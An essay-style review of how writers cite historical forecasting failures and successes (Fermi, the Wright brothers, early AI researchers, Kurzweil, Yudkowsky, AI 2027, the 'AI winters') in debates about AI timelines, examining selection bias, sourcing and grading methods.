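In Ord's main text, Enrico Fermi tells Szilard in 1939 that a chain reaction is a "remote possibility", and four years later he is overseeing the first one. A footnote gives the rest of the conversation. When asked what he meant, Fermi said ten percent. Rabi, who was there, answered that ten percent isn't remote if it means we may die of it. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay presents the same estimate as Fermi's "90% confidence" that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible.

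Most people would take "remote possibility" to mean far less than 10%, so a reader who skips the footnote will think Fermi was wildly wrong. MichaelA points out that he may not have been wrong in any useful sense. One in ten of the things a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 10% will happen, and this may have been one of them. If instead half of the things Fermi rated at 10% came true, this outcome would have been five times as probable. A likelihood ratio of 5 is modest evidence against him, and it is that high only if nobody chose the case because it came out badly. Learning more would require a larger, unbiased set of his predictions.

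The commenters disagreed about how much the number matters. One said that MichaelA had confirmed every fact he checked and had found no evidence against the usual reading of the story. Another said that learning about the 10% changed how they saw the story. A third argued that the distinction makes little practical difference, because if experts who privately believe 10% say "remote", the public is as badly informed as if the experts had misjudged the odds. This commenter added that Fermi, four years before the first reactor, evidently lacked most of the information he needed to tell whether one was possible, whichever small number he had named. MichaelA replied that bad communication and bad judgment have different remedies. Asking an expert for a number, as someone asked Fermi, helps with the first but may make things worse with the second, because people may fix on a precise figure that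 is wrong.

Other accounts suggest that Fermi was uncertain rather than dismissive. According to the American Institute of Physics's history site, splitting uranium didn't necessarily mean that a chain reaction would follow, and physicists had to settle this first. Herbert Anderson, who worked with Fermi at Columbia University, recalled that Fermi called him in and began writing on the blackboard all the experiments to be done. Szilard later said that both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst.

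Yudkowsky also says Fermi predicted that net power from fission would be fifty years off, even if it was possible. He says he believes Fermi made the prediction in about 1940, but he didn't keep the citation. It would be a much clearer failure than the ten percent estimate, but readers can't count it until someone finds the source.

The story has since changed in the retelling. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, puts the ten percent in the main text. In this version Fermi's first response is "Nuts!", and the page credits him with changing his behaviour before the technology existed. It also responds to people who defend his initial doubt, arguing that one can always find plausible arguments against things that are true. This is a fair warning about excusing errors in hindsight, but hindsight can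 also make a reasonable doubt look foolish. The page also concludes that first intuitions are "often" a bad guide to drastic change, but supports this with only one case.

### The secrecy of the Manhattan Project

Yudkowsky writes that most of the world learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima, and he gives substantial probability to AGI arriving the same way, with little sign of it outside the project that builds it. MichaelA objects that the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, was a secret wartime military programme. Harry Truman didn't learn of it until he became president, and most of the people who worked on it didn't know its purpose. Outsiders could hardly have noticed what a government was hiding from them, and MichaelA's impression in 2020 was that AI development was, if anything, worryingly open. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at AI Impacts, replied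 that what matters is whether AI research will be open when the crucial advances come. He thought it would quite likely be closed by then, so only insiders would have warning.

MichaelA also thought that more people expected the bomb than Yudkowsky's account suggests, since Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had nuclear programmes too. Public events before the research became secret support this view. According to the Nuclear Museum, news of fission spread quickly in 1939, and physicists in Britain, France, Italy, Russia and the United States rushed to repeat the experiment. That August, Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might already be working on a bomb. Einstein had earlier shared Rutherford's doubts, so an essayist could cite him either as an expert who dismissed atomic energy or as one who warned of the bomb six years before it was built.

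Yudkowsky can accept all of this, since he expects signs before AGI and argues that people will dispute what they mean. Roosevelt's response fits that description, since he set up a committee but it was poorly funded. The case therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that warnings don't produce agreement better than it supports his claim that even insiders fail to see a technology coming.

### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

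Ord and Yudkowsky both report that in 1901, two years before the first powered flight, Wilbur Wright said it was fifty years away. The evidence is Wright's 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, in which he confessed to having made this prediction to his brother Orville.

Wright recalled this private remark seven years later, as a successful inventor, in a speech about how hopeless the problem had once seemed. MichaelA suggests that Wright might have invented the story, unintentionally embellished it, or been expressing frustration rather than making a forecast. A commenter objected that these are speculations, and MichaelA has no evidence for any of them. The last is still easy to believe, because the brothers kept working. Even if Wright meant what he said, he said it once, to his brother. The remark is some evidence of how the problem felt to someone close to solving it, which is what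 Yudkowsky wants to know, but very little evidence about the public denials that Ord warns against.

As examples of public denials, Ord refers to a "staggering list" of eminent scientists who thought heavier-than-air flight impossible or decades away, but he names none of them. Yudkowsky's essay links to an unsourced collection of such quotations. MichaelA searched for the first and last quotations in the collection and could substantiate the first, but he found only other pages repeating the last for inspiration.

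### What the list can support

Each fact that MichaelA checked in Ord's footnotes held up, but he disputed how clearly the cases support the conclusion. One commenter thought he was holding them to an unfair standard, because a determined critic could find a reason not to count almost any failed forecast as "serious": the forecast provoked someone, the expert spoke loosely, the work was secret, or the source is doubtful. The commenter doubted that the four cases have worse flaws than the average expert prediction of the twentieth century. This is a good objection, and it can be met by deciding what counts as a forecast before looking at how the forecasts turned out. The same rule applies to authors looking for failures, who are just as free to count a remark to one's brother as a forecast.

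None of the three authors explains in these passages how they chose the cases. MichaelA suspected that the authors had influenced one another. If so, their agreement reflects one search for examples rather than three. He also quoted Luke Muehlhauser's observation that, in arguments over long-range forecasting in general, authors who think it feasible list a few forecasts that look prescient, while those who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly.

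Another commenter defended small samples, arguing that someone who has no idea how heavy a jelly baby is learns a great deal from weighing one. That works because the person picks the jelly baby at random from the packet. MichaelA answered that representativeness was a bigger problem here than the number of cases.

Kokotajlo made the best defence of the list by arguing that the pool of comparable cases may be small. If there have been only 100 important technological advances, and nuclear weapons and aeroplanes are two of them, then at least 2% of important advances took almost the whole world by surprise. He thought both might belong in the top 20, which would raise the minimum to 10%. MichaelA accepted the point for the most important technologies, which everyone in the exchange cares about most. Kokotajlo admitted that he had no principled way to rank importance, and the figures depend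 on both inventions having been near-total surprises. A minimum of between 2% and 10% is still ample support for Ord's claim, but Yudkowsky's "very often" would require a much higher figure.

### A wider sample of technologies

Kokotajlo also proposed a less biased set of cases, from a study he had helped to write. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looks for sudden jumps in technological progress. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate came at once. Suppose a technology has been improving by 2 units a year and stands at 600, and five years later someone reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged that it clearly broke from an established trend.

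They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives.

| Jumps found in the trend | Trends, out of 38 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 10 years or more | 20 | 53% |
| At least one of 100 years or more | 15 | 39% |
| At least one of 100 years or more that was also robust | 12 | 32% |

Ten events produced all the large robust jumps. Across the trends, these jumps accounted for an average of 14% of total progress.

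AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the researchers found the trends. They collected around ninety suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt by asking on Facebook and Quora, searching Google Images for graphs with sudden jumps, and offering a bounty, which Discover magazine put at $50 to $500 for a strong example. They preferred cases that looked likely to contain a jump and had data that were easy to find, and they left about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished. They say the set is probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps and treat their percentages as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are in similar trends. The sample is also lopsided in subject, since four of the ten events come from three measures of speed across the Atlantic.

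The sample in Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*, isn't random either, but readers know which way it is biased, and the researchers published the trends that showed no jump. Grace notes that several famous inventions fell short of their expectations. Penicillin caused no jump in the syphilis trends they checked, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin caused at most a moderate one in a noisy trend. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, jumped by even ten years' worth of progress, though she warns that two is not very many. An author working from memory would probably have put penicillin and the cotton gin near the top of a list of sudden breakthroughs.

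Nuclear weapons delivered about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate in explosive energy per unit of weight, though it isn't clear that they were more cost-effective. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was slow and could fly only a few hundred feet. Grace estimates that even if it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. The jump in flight came in 1919, when, after years of improvement, aeroplanes could cross the Atlantic without stopping, at about four times the speed of the fastest liners.

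Estimating how common jumps are requires choosing technologies without looking for jumps. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a forecaster who had worked on the question before took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology and judged each one mainly by reading its Wikipedia entry. He thought that 19 had a jump, 13 might have, and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the technologies) and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 8%. AI Impacts had already studied eight of the 50 technologies and found jumps in three. The forecaster had rated seven of those eight as plausibly big jumps, so his quick judgments may well be too generous.

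Neither study measured whether experts were surprised. Grace thinks someone who followed the rising speed of rockets could have forecast the jump in 1957, when the first intercontinental missiles crossed the threshold. Smooth progress can surprise people too. A commenter on the Wikipedia-based study objected that a trend may look continuous on a graph that a few specialists watched, or that someone drew years later, while its effects seem abrupt to everyone else. Large ships, for example, improved gradually, but the change seemed abrupt to Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns.

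Kokotajlo suggested checking how many of the jumps that AI Impacts had found surprised people at the time, and by how much. The same check would test Yudkowsky's premise directly if it were applied to a list of inventions fixed in advance. MichaelA said he would be glad to see the data whichever side they supported, but he thought Muehlhauser's work on old forecasts suggested that at least some versions of the project would be hard to do.

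## Failed AI predictions and the records of individual forecasters

Writers who doubt that AI will advance quickly cite their own list of expert errors. They argue that researchers have promised human-level machines since the 1950s, that those promises failed, and that today's forecasts will fail too. Muehlhauser had come across this argument, and for his 2016 study he tracked down many published predictions to read them in context. The argument holds only if most of the old forecasts were too early and whatever made them too early still affects forecasters. Quoting famous predictions can't establish the second condition.

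### The stock quotations in context

In 1960, Simon forecast that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years. Popular lists leave out the accompanying passage, which discussed how people and machines would divide work by comparative advantage, with each side doing what it is relatively best at, even if one side is better at everything. He expected people to keep an advantage in some manual and face-to-face jobs and in problems that nobody had reduced to a routine. He thought people would do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and somewhat more of the upkeep of the system that did that work.

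Muehlhauser therefore finds it unclear whether Simon meant human-level AI. Even in context, the forecast was partly wrong, because Simon wrote that machines would be technologically capable of any work, and in 1980 they weren't. But he wasn't predicting that they would take everyone's job.

The other favourite example comes from the 1970 *Life* article in which Darrach exaggerated what Shakey could do. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that within three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky vehemently denied the quotation when he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal, though Muehlhauser doesn't know whether a copy survives. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and Bertram Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for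 the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

Minsky may not be a reliable witness either. In an interview published in 1997, he recalled sharing the view of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no similar remark by McCarthy before 1977, and no sign of Minsky agreeing with it before 1981. By then the early optimistic predictions had visibly failed, so it was safer to remember having believed in such a wide range.

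Even someone who trusts Darrach should quote more of his article. He reported that other AI researchers thought Minsky's timetable was wishful and often said they would need 15 years instead. He also wrote that many computer scientists dismissed talk of computer autonomy as "cybernetic hoopla".

Even without these two quotations, the record contains plenty of real optimism. In the 1957 talk that included his chess forecast, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also said that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. In 1961, when he was 33, Minsky said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". His 1967 forecast of success within a generation is also authentic.

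In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or until some time between about 1972 and 1989, provided that anyone built one in the next century. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines could take over the hardest problems of science. In 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970 his central estimate moved from about 1979 to about 1994, although he wasn't predicting exactly the same thing. None of the machines he predicted had appeared by the dates he gave.

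### What other researchers expected

An essayist could make the field look sensible by choosing equally genuine quotations from the same years. In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider described a future partnership between people and computers. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines wouldn't do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. By his reckoning, that left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

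Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, argued in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a type of computer that did not yet exist. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, admitted that he was no expert on computers. At a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy told Pierce that his view of the subject was almost completely false, and Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky then offered to bet on what an existing IBM computer could eventually learn to read, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

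The 1972 survey of computer scientists is better evidence than either set of quotations. Only about a quarter of respondents shared the optimism of the famous ones, but well over half expected machines with adult human-level intelligence within 50 years, and no such machine existed by 2022. A sceptic can therefore show, without quoting Minsky, that most of these researchers predicted this too early. The survey doesn't record how confident respondents were, and Muehlhauser knew of no other survey on the question until 2005.

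The claim that experts have *always* promised human-level AI soon is harder to defend. Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions published between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz, all of which extrapolated the growth of computing power. The evidence is mixed, but Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial programs.

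Muehlhauser thinks he might well have believed the optimists at the time if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. After more than 40 hours of serious study, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially if he had read the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of the methods then in use. Muehlhauser had expected Dreyfus to be badly informed, but found him largely right and for roughly the right reasons. He admits that he can't know how the critique would have struck him without hindsight.

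If he is right, the early record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that rest on the confidence of a few prominent researchers. It is a much weaker reason to distrust forecasts based on something else, such as measured progress. Nor does the fact that someone famous once predicted an early date by itself make a late date more likely.

### What the collections of forecasts can show

A large database of predictions seems to avoid the problem of selected quotations. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI, from the 1950s onwards. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found that 95 of them gave a usable date for human-level AI, and assigned each a single median year.

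The 65 forecasts that Muehlhauser sorted come from a later version of this collection, which AI Impacts edited to remove duplicates and some entries that looked like biased picks. About 70% of the 65 still come from the first AI scientists, the 1990s futurists and the people Kruel interviewed.

Kruel's interviewees were varied, and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier, but they answered roughly the same questions within about two years. Their answers are more like one small survey than 23 forecasts found separately in the literature. The futurists had been talking to one another for years, many of them on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, so their forecasts aren't independent either. Muehlhauser found several forecasts that met the collection's criteria but weren't in it, and he suspected that a longer search would find many more.

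The way a database counts its entries can also distort it. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have entered the whole 1972 survey as one prediction. If so, the answers of 67 people, most of them cautious, had the same weight as one enthusiastic remark by Good. The database had few other early entries to balance his remark.

Armstrong and Sotala used the 95 dates to test two popular jokes about forecasters. The data did not support the joke that they always predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. The other joke is that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, and this was the most common prediction. They also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. An essay critical of fears about AI cited the comparison as a sign that "no one knows, they just guess".

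The comparison with non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published spreadsheet had no column dividing people into experts and non-experts. It had one for whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning that an expert gave an opinion without further reasons or that a non-expert borrowed one. This label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, the same as the numbers of experts and non-experts in the paper. So an AI researcher who explained his reasoning could count as a non-expert, and a journalist who repeated a researcher's opinion could count as an expert. Good, Moravec, Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups.

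Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed that he had coded the data one way and that a misunderstanding about what the data meant had led to the false conclusion. He pointed out that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had made their data public. Armstrong then compared the forecasters by group:

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
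|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He warned that the data were "incredibly sparse". Still, AGI researchers chose the 10-to-25-year window twice as often as other AI researchers did, and their answers looked much like those of futurists. The correction removes the evidence that expertise makes no difference to forecasts, but it doesn't show that experts' forecasts are reliable. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) had judged expert forecasts of AI's arrival to be generally unreliable. Part of its case, that experts contradict one another so widely that many of them must be wrong, doesn't depend on the spreadsheet.

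The differences between the groups also suggest that people who publish forecasts expect AI sooner than most. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* names only two substantial biases as plausible: optimists are more likely to become experts, and their predictions are more likely to be published. AI Impacts roughly estimated the gap between published statements and surveys at less than a decade. That would justify adding some years to a typical published forecast, but not ignoring all such forecasts. AI Impacts thinks they are less reliable than many other kinds of prediction but may still be fairly informative.

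### A list that called itself cherry-picked

Selection is at least as much of a problem in judging one person's record. In the spring of 2022, Yudkowsky published an essay suggesting that humanity was almost certain to die because of AI and could at best "die with dignity". Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, replied that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk more weight than that of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time. He supported this with six examples, which his heading called "cherry-picked".

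Garfinkel considered two of the examples fairly clear. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he thought its misuse could destroy the planet. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

The other examples depend more on the judgment of the person grading them. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team with a few deep insights building an AI in a basement that would then rapidly improve itself. Garfinkel thought the following decade, in which progress took huge amounts of computing power and data, was strong evidence against this scenario. He also accused Yudkowsky of treating two sets of arguments for AI risk as stronger than they were, and of never publicly addressing his mixed record.

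Garfinkel acknowledged that a fuller review would surely look better for Yudkowsky, and gave a roughly 50% chance that he would end up wanting to correct something in his own list. In a footnote, he said that cherry-picking from someone's record is normally bad even if the writer admits to it, but he hoped it was fair for someone who already commands great respect and often draws attention to his own successes. He also noted an error by Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, who had praised Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end.

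The examples can support part of what Garfinkel wanted to show. He claimed that Yudkowsky's record is "at best fairly mixed", and a few serious misses are enough to show that, however he found them. They also refute the belief that Yudkowsky is nearly always right about technology. But to advise readers on how much weight to give Yudkowsky compared with other people, Garfinkel also needed those people's records, graded in the same way, and he didn't provide them.

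After a long discussion, Garfinkel explained how he had chosen the examples and said that leaving this explanation out of the post was a significant oversight. Some years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the community worried about AI. He came away thinking that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. For the post, he used the first examples that came to mind, intending them to represent the main belief of each stage. He then realised that they might well be a biased sample. A thorough count would have taken more time than he wanted to spend, so he dropped the claim that they were representative and labelled them as cherry-picked.

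This account makes the examples somewhat more informative, because Garfinkel had read widely in the old material and wasn't looking for embarrassing remarks when he formed his impression. But nobody knows how many predictions he read or how many had come true, and the examples people remember first tend to be the most striking. He also conceded that he hadn't properly supported his central claim about deference, and that he might drop one of the six examples after further thought.

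A reader of Garfinkel's link-post on the forum LessWrong asked why he hadn't used a fairer set of examples if he knew his were cherry-picked. The objection has some force, because readers who are told that examples are cherry-picked still don't know how large the bias is. Garfinkel could reply that Yudkowsky's admirers had already publicised his successes, so a list of failures would bring readers closer to the full record. That is a reasonable defence for readers who know the successes, but it doesn't work for newcomers, whom Garfinkel worried about most.

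Another critic objected to the examples themselves. He compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay and quoted Yudkowsky's website, where Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Yudkowsky had called the 2001 forecast "only a guess". The critic still agreed with Yudkowsky about sudden progress and the disputed arguments, so he didn't consider those examples errors. He was confident he could write a more damaging post about any other leading figure in the movement.

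One reply was that disowning an opinion doesn't remove a failed prediction from a person's record. The critic answered that we should still trust someone more if they have learned from a mistake. Garfinkel agreed that this was relevant, but hadn't found Yudkowsky explaining what his early errors had taught him about forecasting. The critic pointed to a later essay in which Yudkowsky mocks his own 1999 forecasts, says he had not yet learned to put probabilities on such things, and objects to people who use their own youthful errors to argue that nobody else can do better. Garfinkel thought the school essay was a poor comparison, because few 20-year-olds conclude that a technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organisation to deal with it.

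The most serious objection was that lists like this penalise people who make bold claims in public. A commenter argued that most of the AI risk thinkers about whom no such list could be written had never made any big claims. If readers judged everyone this way, the commenter said, original thinkers would be "downweighted to oblivion via cherrypicked examples" and replaced by cautious people who mostly repeat the consensus.

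Suppose one forecaster makes 200 public predictions and 10% of them fail badly, while another makes ten and 40% fail badly. A critic can choose six examples from the first forecaster's 20 failures but can find only four from the second, even though the first is far more reliable. A fair comparison would also account for how difficult the predictions were.

The objection doesn't show that Yudkowsky's probabilities deserve special trust. Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and giving accurate probabilities are separate abilities. Somebody deciding whether to study a neglected danger may want the most original thinker available. But a record of overconfidence is relevant to dividing money between AI and pandemics, because that decision depends on whether the risk is 5% or 99%. Several of Garfinkel's critics agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident.

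People also apply different standards to successes and failures. One commenter complained that someone had refused to count Yudkowsky's successes as a track record, because they were general statements rather than forecasts with probabilities, and had then promoted Garfinkel's list of equally general failures. A critic can reasonably count general statements or exclude them, as long as the same rule applies to successes and failures.

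### Scoring everything Kurzweil predicted

The obvious remedy for cherry-picking is to grade every prediction a forecaster made for a given date. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, is a good subject because he makes so many. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, giving himself a score of 86%.

Volunteers organised by Armstrong were much harsher about Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. They divided these into 105 statements, and 34 assessors rated them on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with "weakly true", "cannot decide" and "weakly false" in between. Only 12% of their ratings were "true". The two scores aren't directly comparable, since the later predictions looked about twice as far ahead. But Kurzweil was also marking his own work, and a forecaster can judge a prediction by what he remembers meaning instead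 of what he wrote.

Grading the whole set doesn't remove every choice, because someone still has to turn 34 opinions into a verdict. A LessWrong writer recounted the volunteers' ratings in several ways, after removing nine assessors who had skipped a substantial number of predictions:

| Rule for calling a prediction true | Predictions that pass, out of 105 |
|---|---|
| Mean rating below 1.5 | 3 |
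| Median rating of 1 | 6 |
| Mean rating below 2 | 8 |
| Most common rating of 1 | 14 |

An author could report a success rate of 3% or 13% from the same ratings without leaving out any predictions. Part of the spread comes from vague wording in the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that cochlear implants would be very effective and widely used. "True" was the most common rating, but enough assessors chose 4 or 5 to pull the mean to about 2.5. The assessors probably disagreed about what "widely used" means, or hadn't looked up the figures.

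Two writers drew opposite conclusions from these ratings. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, considered Kurzweil's record somewhere between mediocre and fine. He added the "weakly true" ratings to the "true" ones and compared the total with the two kinds of "false". Dan Luu, a software engineer and blogger, objected that a prediction that falls short of "true" is false as written. He rounded each prediction's mean rating and counted 3 of the 105 as true, 32 as false and 70 in between. He also argued that Karnofsky's 12% was meaningless as a success rate, because assessors could skip any prediction, so some predictions contributed more ratings than others.

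Luu is right about the 12%, which measures how often assessors chose a rating, not how many predictions came true. But his strict reading ignores how close a false prediction came. If one forecaster predicted in 1960 that something unlikely would happen by 2010 and it happened in 2011, and another predicted that something else would happen by 1965 and it still hasn't, both predictions are false, but the first forecaster plainly knew more about the future. Karnofsky's method, in turn, gives a vague or half-right statement the same credit as an exact one.

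Karnofsky and Luu also studied different people. Karnofsky drew on predictions by the celebrated science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for his broader argument that past futurists have an acceptable record. Luu took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and kept those whose predictions were old enough to check. He wanted to learn which methods of prediction work, and he was far less impressed by the futurists' record than Karnofsky was.

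Luu used a list of futurists that other people had compiled, so he couldn't choose names to suit his conclusion. But the list still favors famous futurists, and a futurist may become famous for being right or for being entertaining. The same is true of the three novelists. Neither sample shows how well an ordinary specialist would have done.

Luu also refused to grade statements that something "may" happen, since no outcome could prove them wrong. One reader was annoyed that he criticised futurists for being too certain but excluded their uncertain predictions, then decided the rule was fair because a bare "may" is worse for building a record than a firm prediction or a stated probability. Luu's scores therefore cover only confident predictions, so a futurist who hedged nine statements and was wrong about the tenth would score zero.

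### Recent forecasts graded as a set

Recent forecasters have made this kind of checking easier by publishing detailed predictions. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how AI might become superhuman within a few years and includes many specific predictions for 2025. In early 2026 the forecasters graded those predictions and estimated that progress on the measurable quantities had been very roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

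A critic could truthfully report that *AI 2027* was running late after less than a year, and an admirer could use the same grades to quote a string of descriptions that came true. The forecasters graded their own work, as Kurzweil had, but their result was less flattering, and they published the comparison. One year's results can't settle whether the scenario's later, more dramatic predictions will fail.

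Other forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament for specialists and for "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it an 8.6% chance. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several other AI tests, the superforecasters by more.

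The olympiad question is the easiest result to quote against superforecasters, but it is only one of dozens that the institute has been able to check. Across all of them, including those on subjects other than AI, neither group was clearly more accurate than the other.

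## Histories of AI told as boom and bust or as the victory of computing power

Essays about the future of AI often rely on one of two histories. In the first, AI goes through booms that end in "winters", which suggests that the present boom will end the same way. In the second, methods that use a lot of computing power keep beating methods that use human expertise, which suggests that more computing power will keep producing better AI. The episodes in these histories are harder to grade than forecasts, because the historian decides when each one began and ended and which events belong to it. A forecast has a date and a wording, so two people can grade it separately and compare their results.

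### The usual account of two winters

In the usual account, the optimism of the 1960s gave way to a first AI winter. Expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, set off a boom in the early 1980s, and a second winter followed when that boom collapsed. Haigh notes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that Wikipedia dates the two winters to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. He thinks the idea of the first winter comes more from online summaries than from scholarly history.

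The story of the first AI winter starts in Britain, where the Science Research Council asked the eminent applied mathematician Lighthill to report on the field. His 1973 report supposedly destroyed British support for AI and led funders elsewhere to ask harder questions.

American researchers had more funding to lose. In the 1960s the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) reportedly spent more on AI than all other funders in the world combined. MIT and Stanford received most of the money, and they didn't have to compete for it formally or promise specific results. In 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding work with no direct military purpose. The agency added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA, and attached more conditions to its grants.

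Haigh gives reasons to doubt essayists' accounts of these events as punishment for hype. The council wanted Lighthill's report as justification for withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. Lighthill supported practical work on automation and research on how the brain works, and opposed only the ambitious attempt to unite them in a science of machine intelligence. Haigh finds it unclear whether the report caused any wider collapse. Congress was responding to Vietnam-era worries about military influence over universities, so its decision isn't good evidence that funders left because AI research had fallen short of its promises.

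The usual dates also leave out a clearer case of disappointment. In 1966 a government-sponsored committee published a damning report on machine translation, and American funding for the subject dried up. This happened in a decade that most histories describe as a golden age, eight years before the first winter is supposed to have begun.

### A growing field with a history of decline

Haigh then looks beyond the famous laboratories to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. Its special interest group for AI, SIGART, had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years of the winter, SIGART had 3,500, or one in eleven ACM members. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

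Haigh's other indicator is Google's Ngram Viewer, which tracks how often a phrase appears in a large body of English text. Use of "artificial intelligence" stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, recovered by 1970 and then grew steadily until 1980.

He suggests that the decline was mostly confined to a few elite institutions. They had received large grants through informal agreements, so DARPA's new rules hurt them most. Their researchers and graduates were also the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. At the main international AI conference in 1977, which had nearly 1,000 registrants, six of the nine invited papers came from Minsky, McCarthy, Simon and Simon's academic descendants. A few years later, SIGART's bulletin described American AI research as a few highly visible sites, many smaller ones, and a scattering of interested people in other fields.

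### Testing Haigh's evidence in the same way

Haigh also chose which evidence to use, and he presents his two indicators as a first step. He suspects that course enrolments, conference attendance and publication counts would show a similar pattern. In a 2023 talk, he added that the 1970s were an important period for AI textbooks and for bringing AI into the computer science curriculum.

All of these figures measure the size of the community or interest in the subject, but the usual account is mainly about money. Someone could join SIGART without a research grant, and a field can gain members while its largest laboratories lose income. Haigh's figures are strong evidence against a general loss of interest in AI. Historians would need to add up grants across several countries to find out whether total funding fell.

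The membership figures also look less impressive when compared with the growth in computer science degrees. SIGART grew by about 23% a year between 1973 and 1978, far faster than the ACM, whose growth was levelling off. But in another *Communications of the ACM* column, "How the AI Boom Went Bust", Haigh reports that American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, an increase of about 20% a year. By that measure, AI was roughly keeping pace with a booming subject, which still doesn't look like a winter.

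In the Ngram data, a book attacking AI counts as much as a book promoting it. Use of the phrase also stalled in the mid-1960s, during what most histories describe as a golden age. Either those histories are wrong about that period too, or use of the phrase is a poor guide to how the field was doing.

Haigh's explanation for the gloomy memories has at least one exception. By that account, Minsky should have remembered the 1970s as a lean decade, because he ran one of the elite laboratories. But in an interview quoted in Katz's *Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), he said that researchers kept trying new experiments through the 1960s, the 1970s and part of the 1980s, before money tightened and the great laboratories disappeared. One man's recollection doesn't refute the explanation, but it does show that not everyone at the top remembered a winter in the 1970s.

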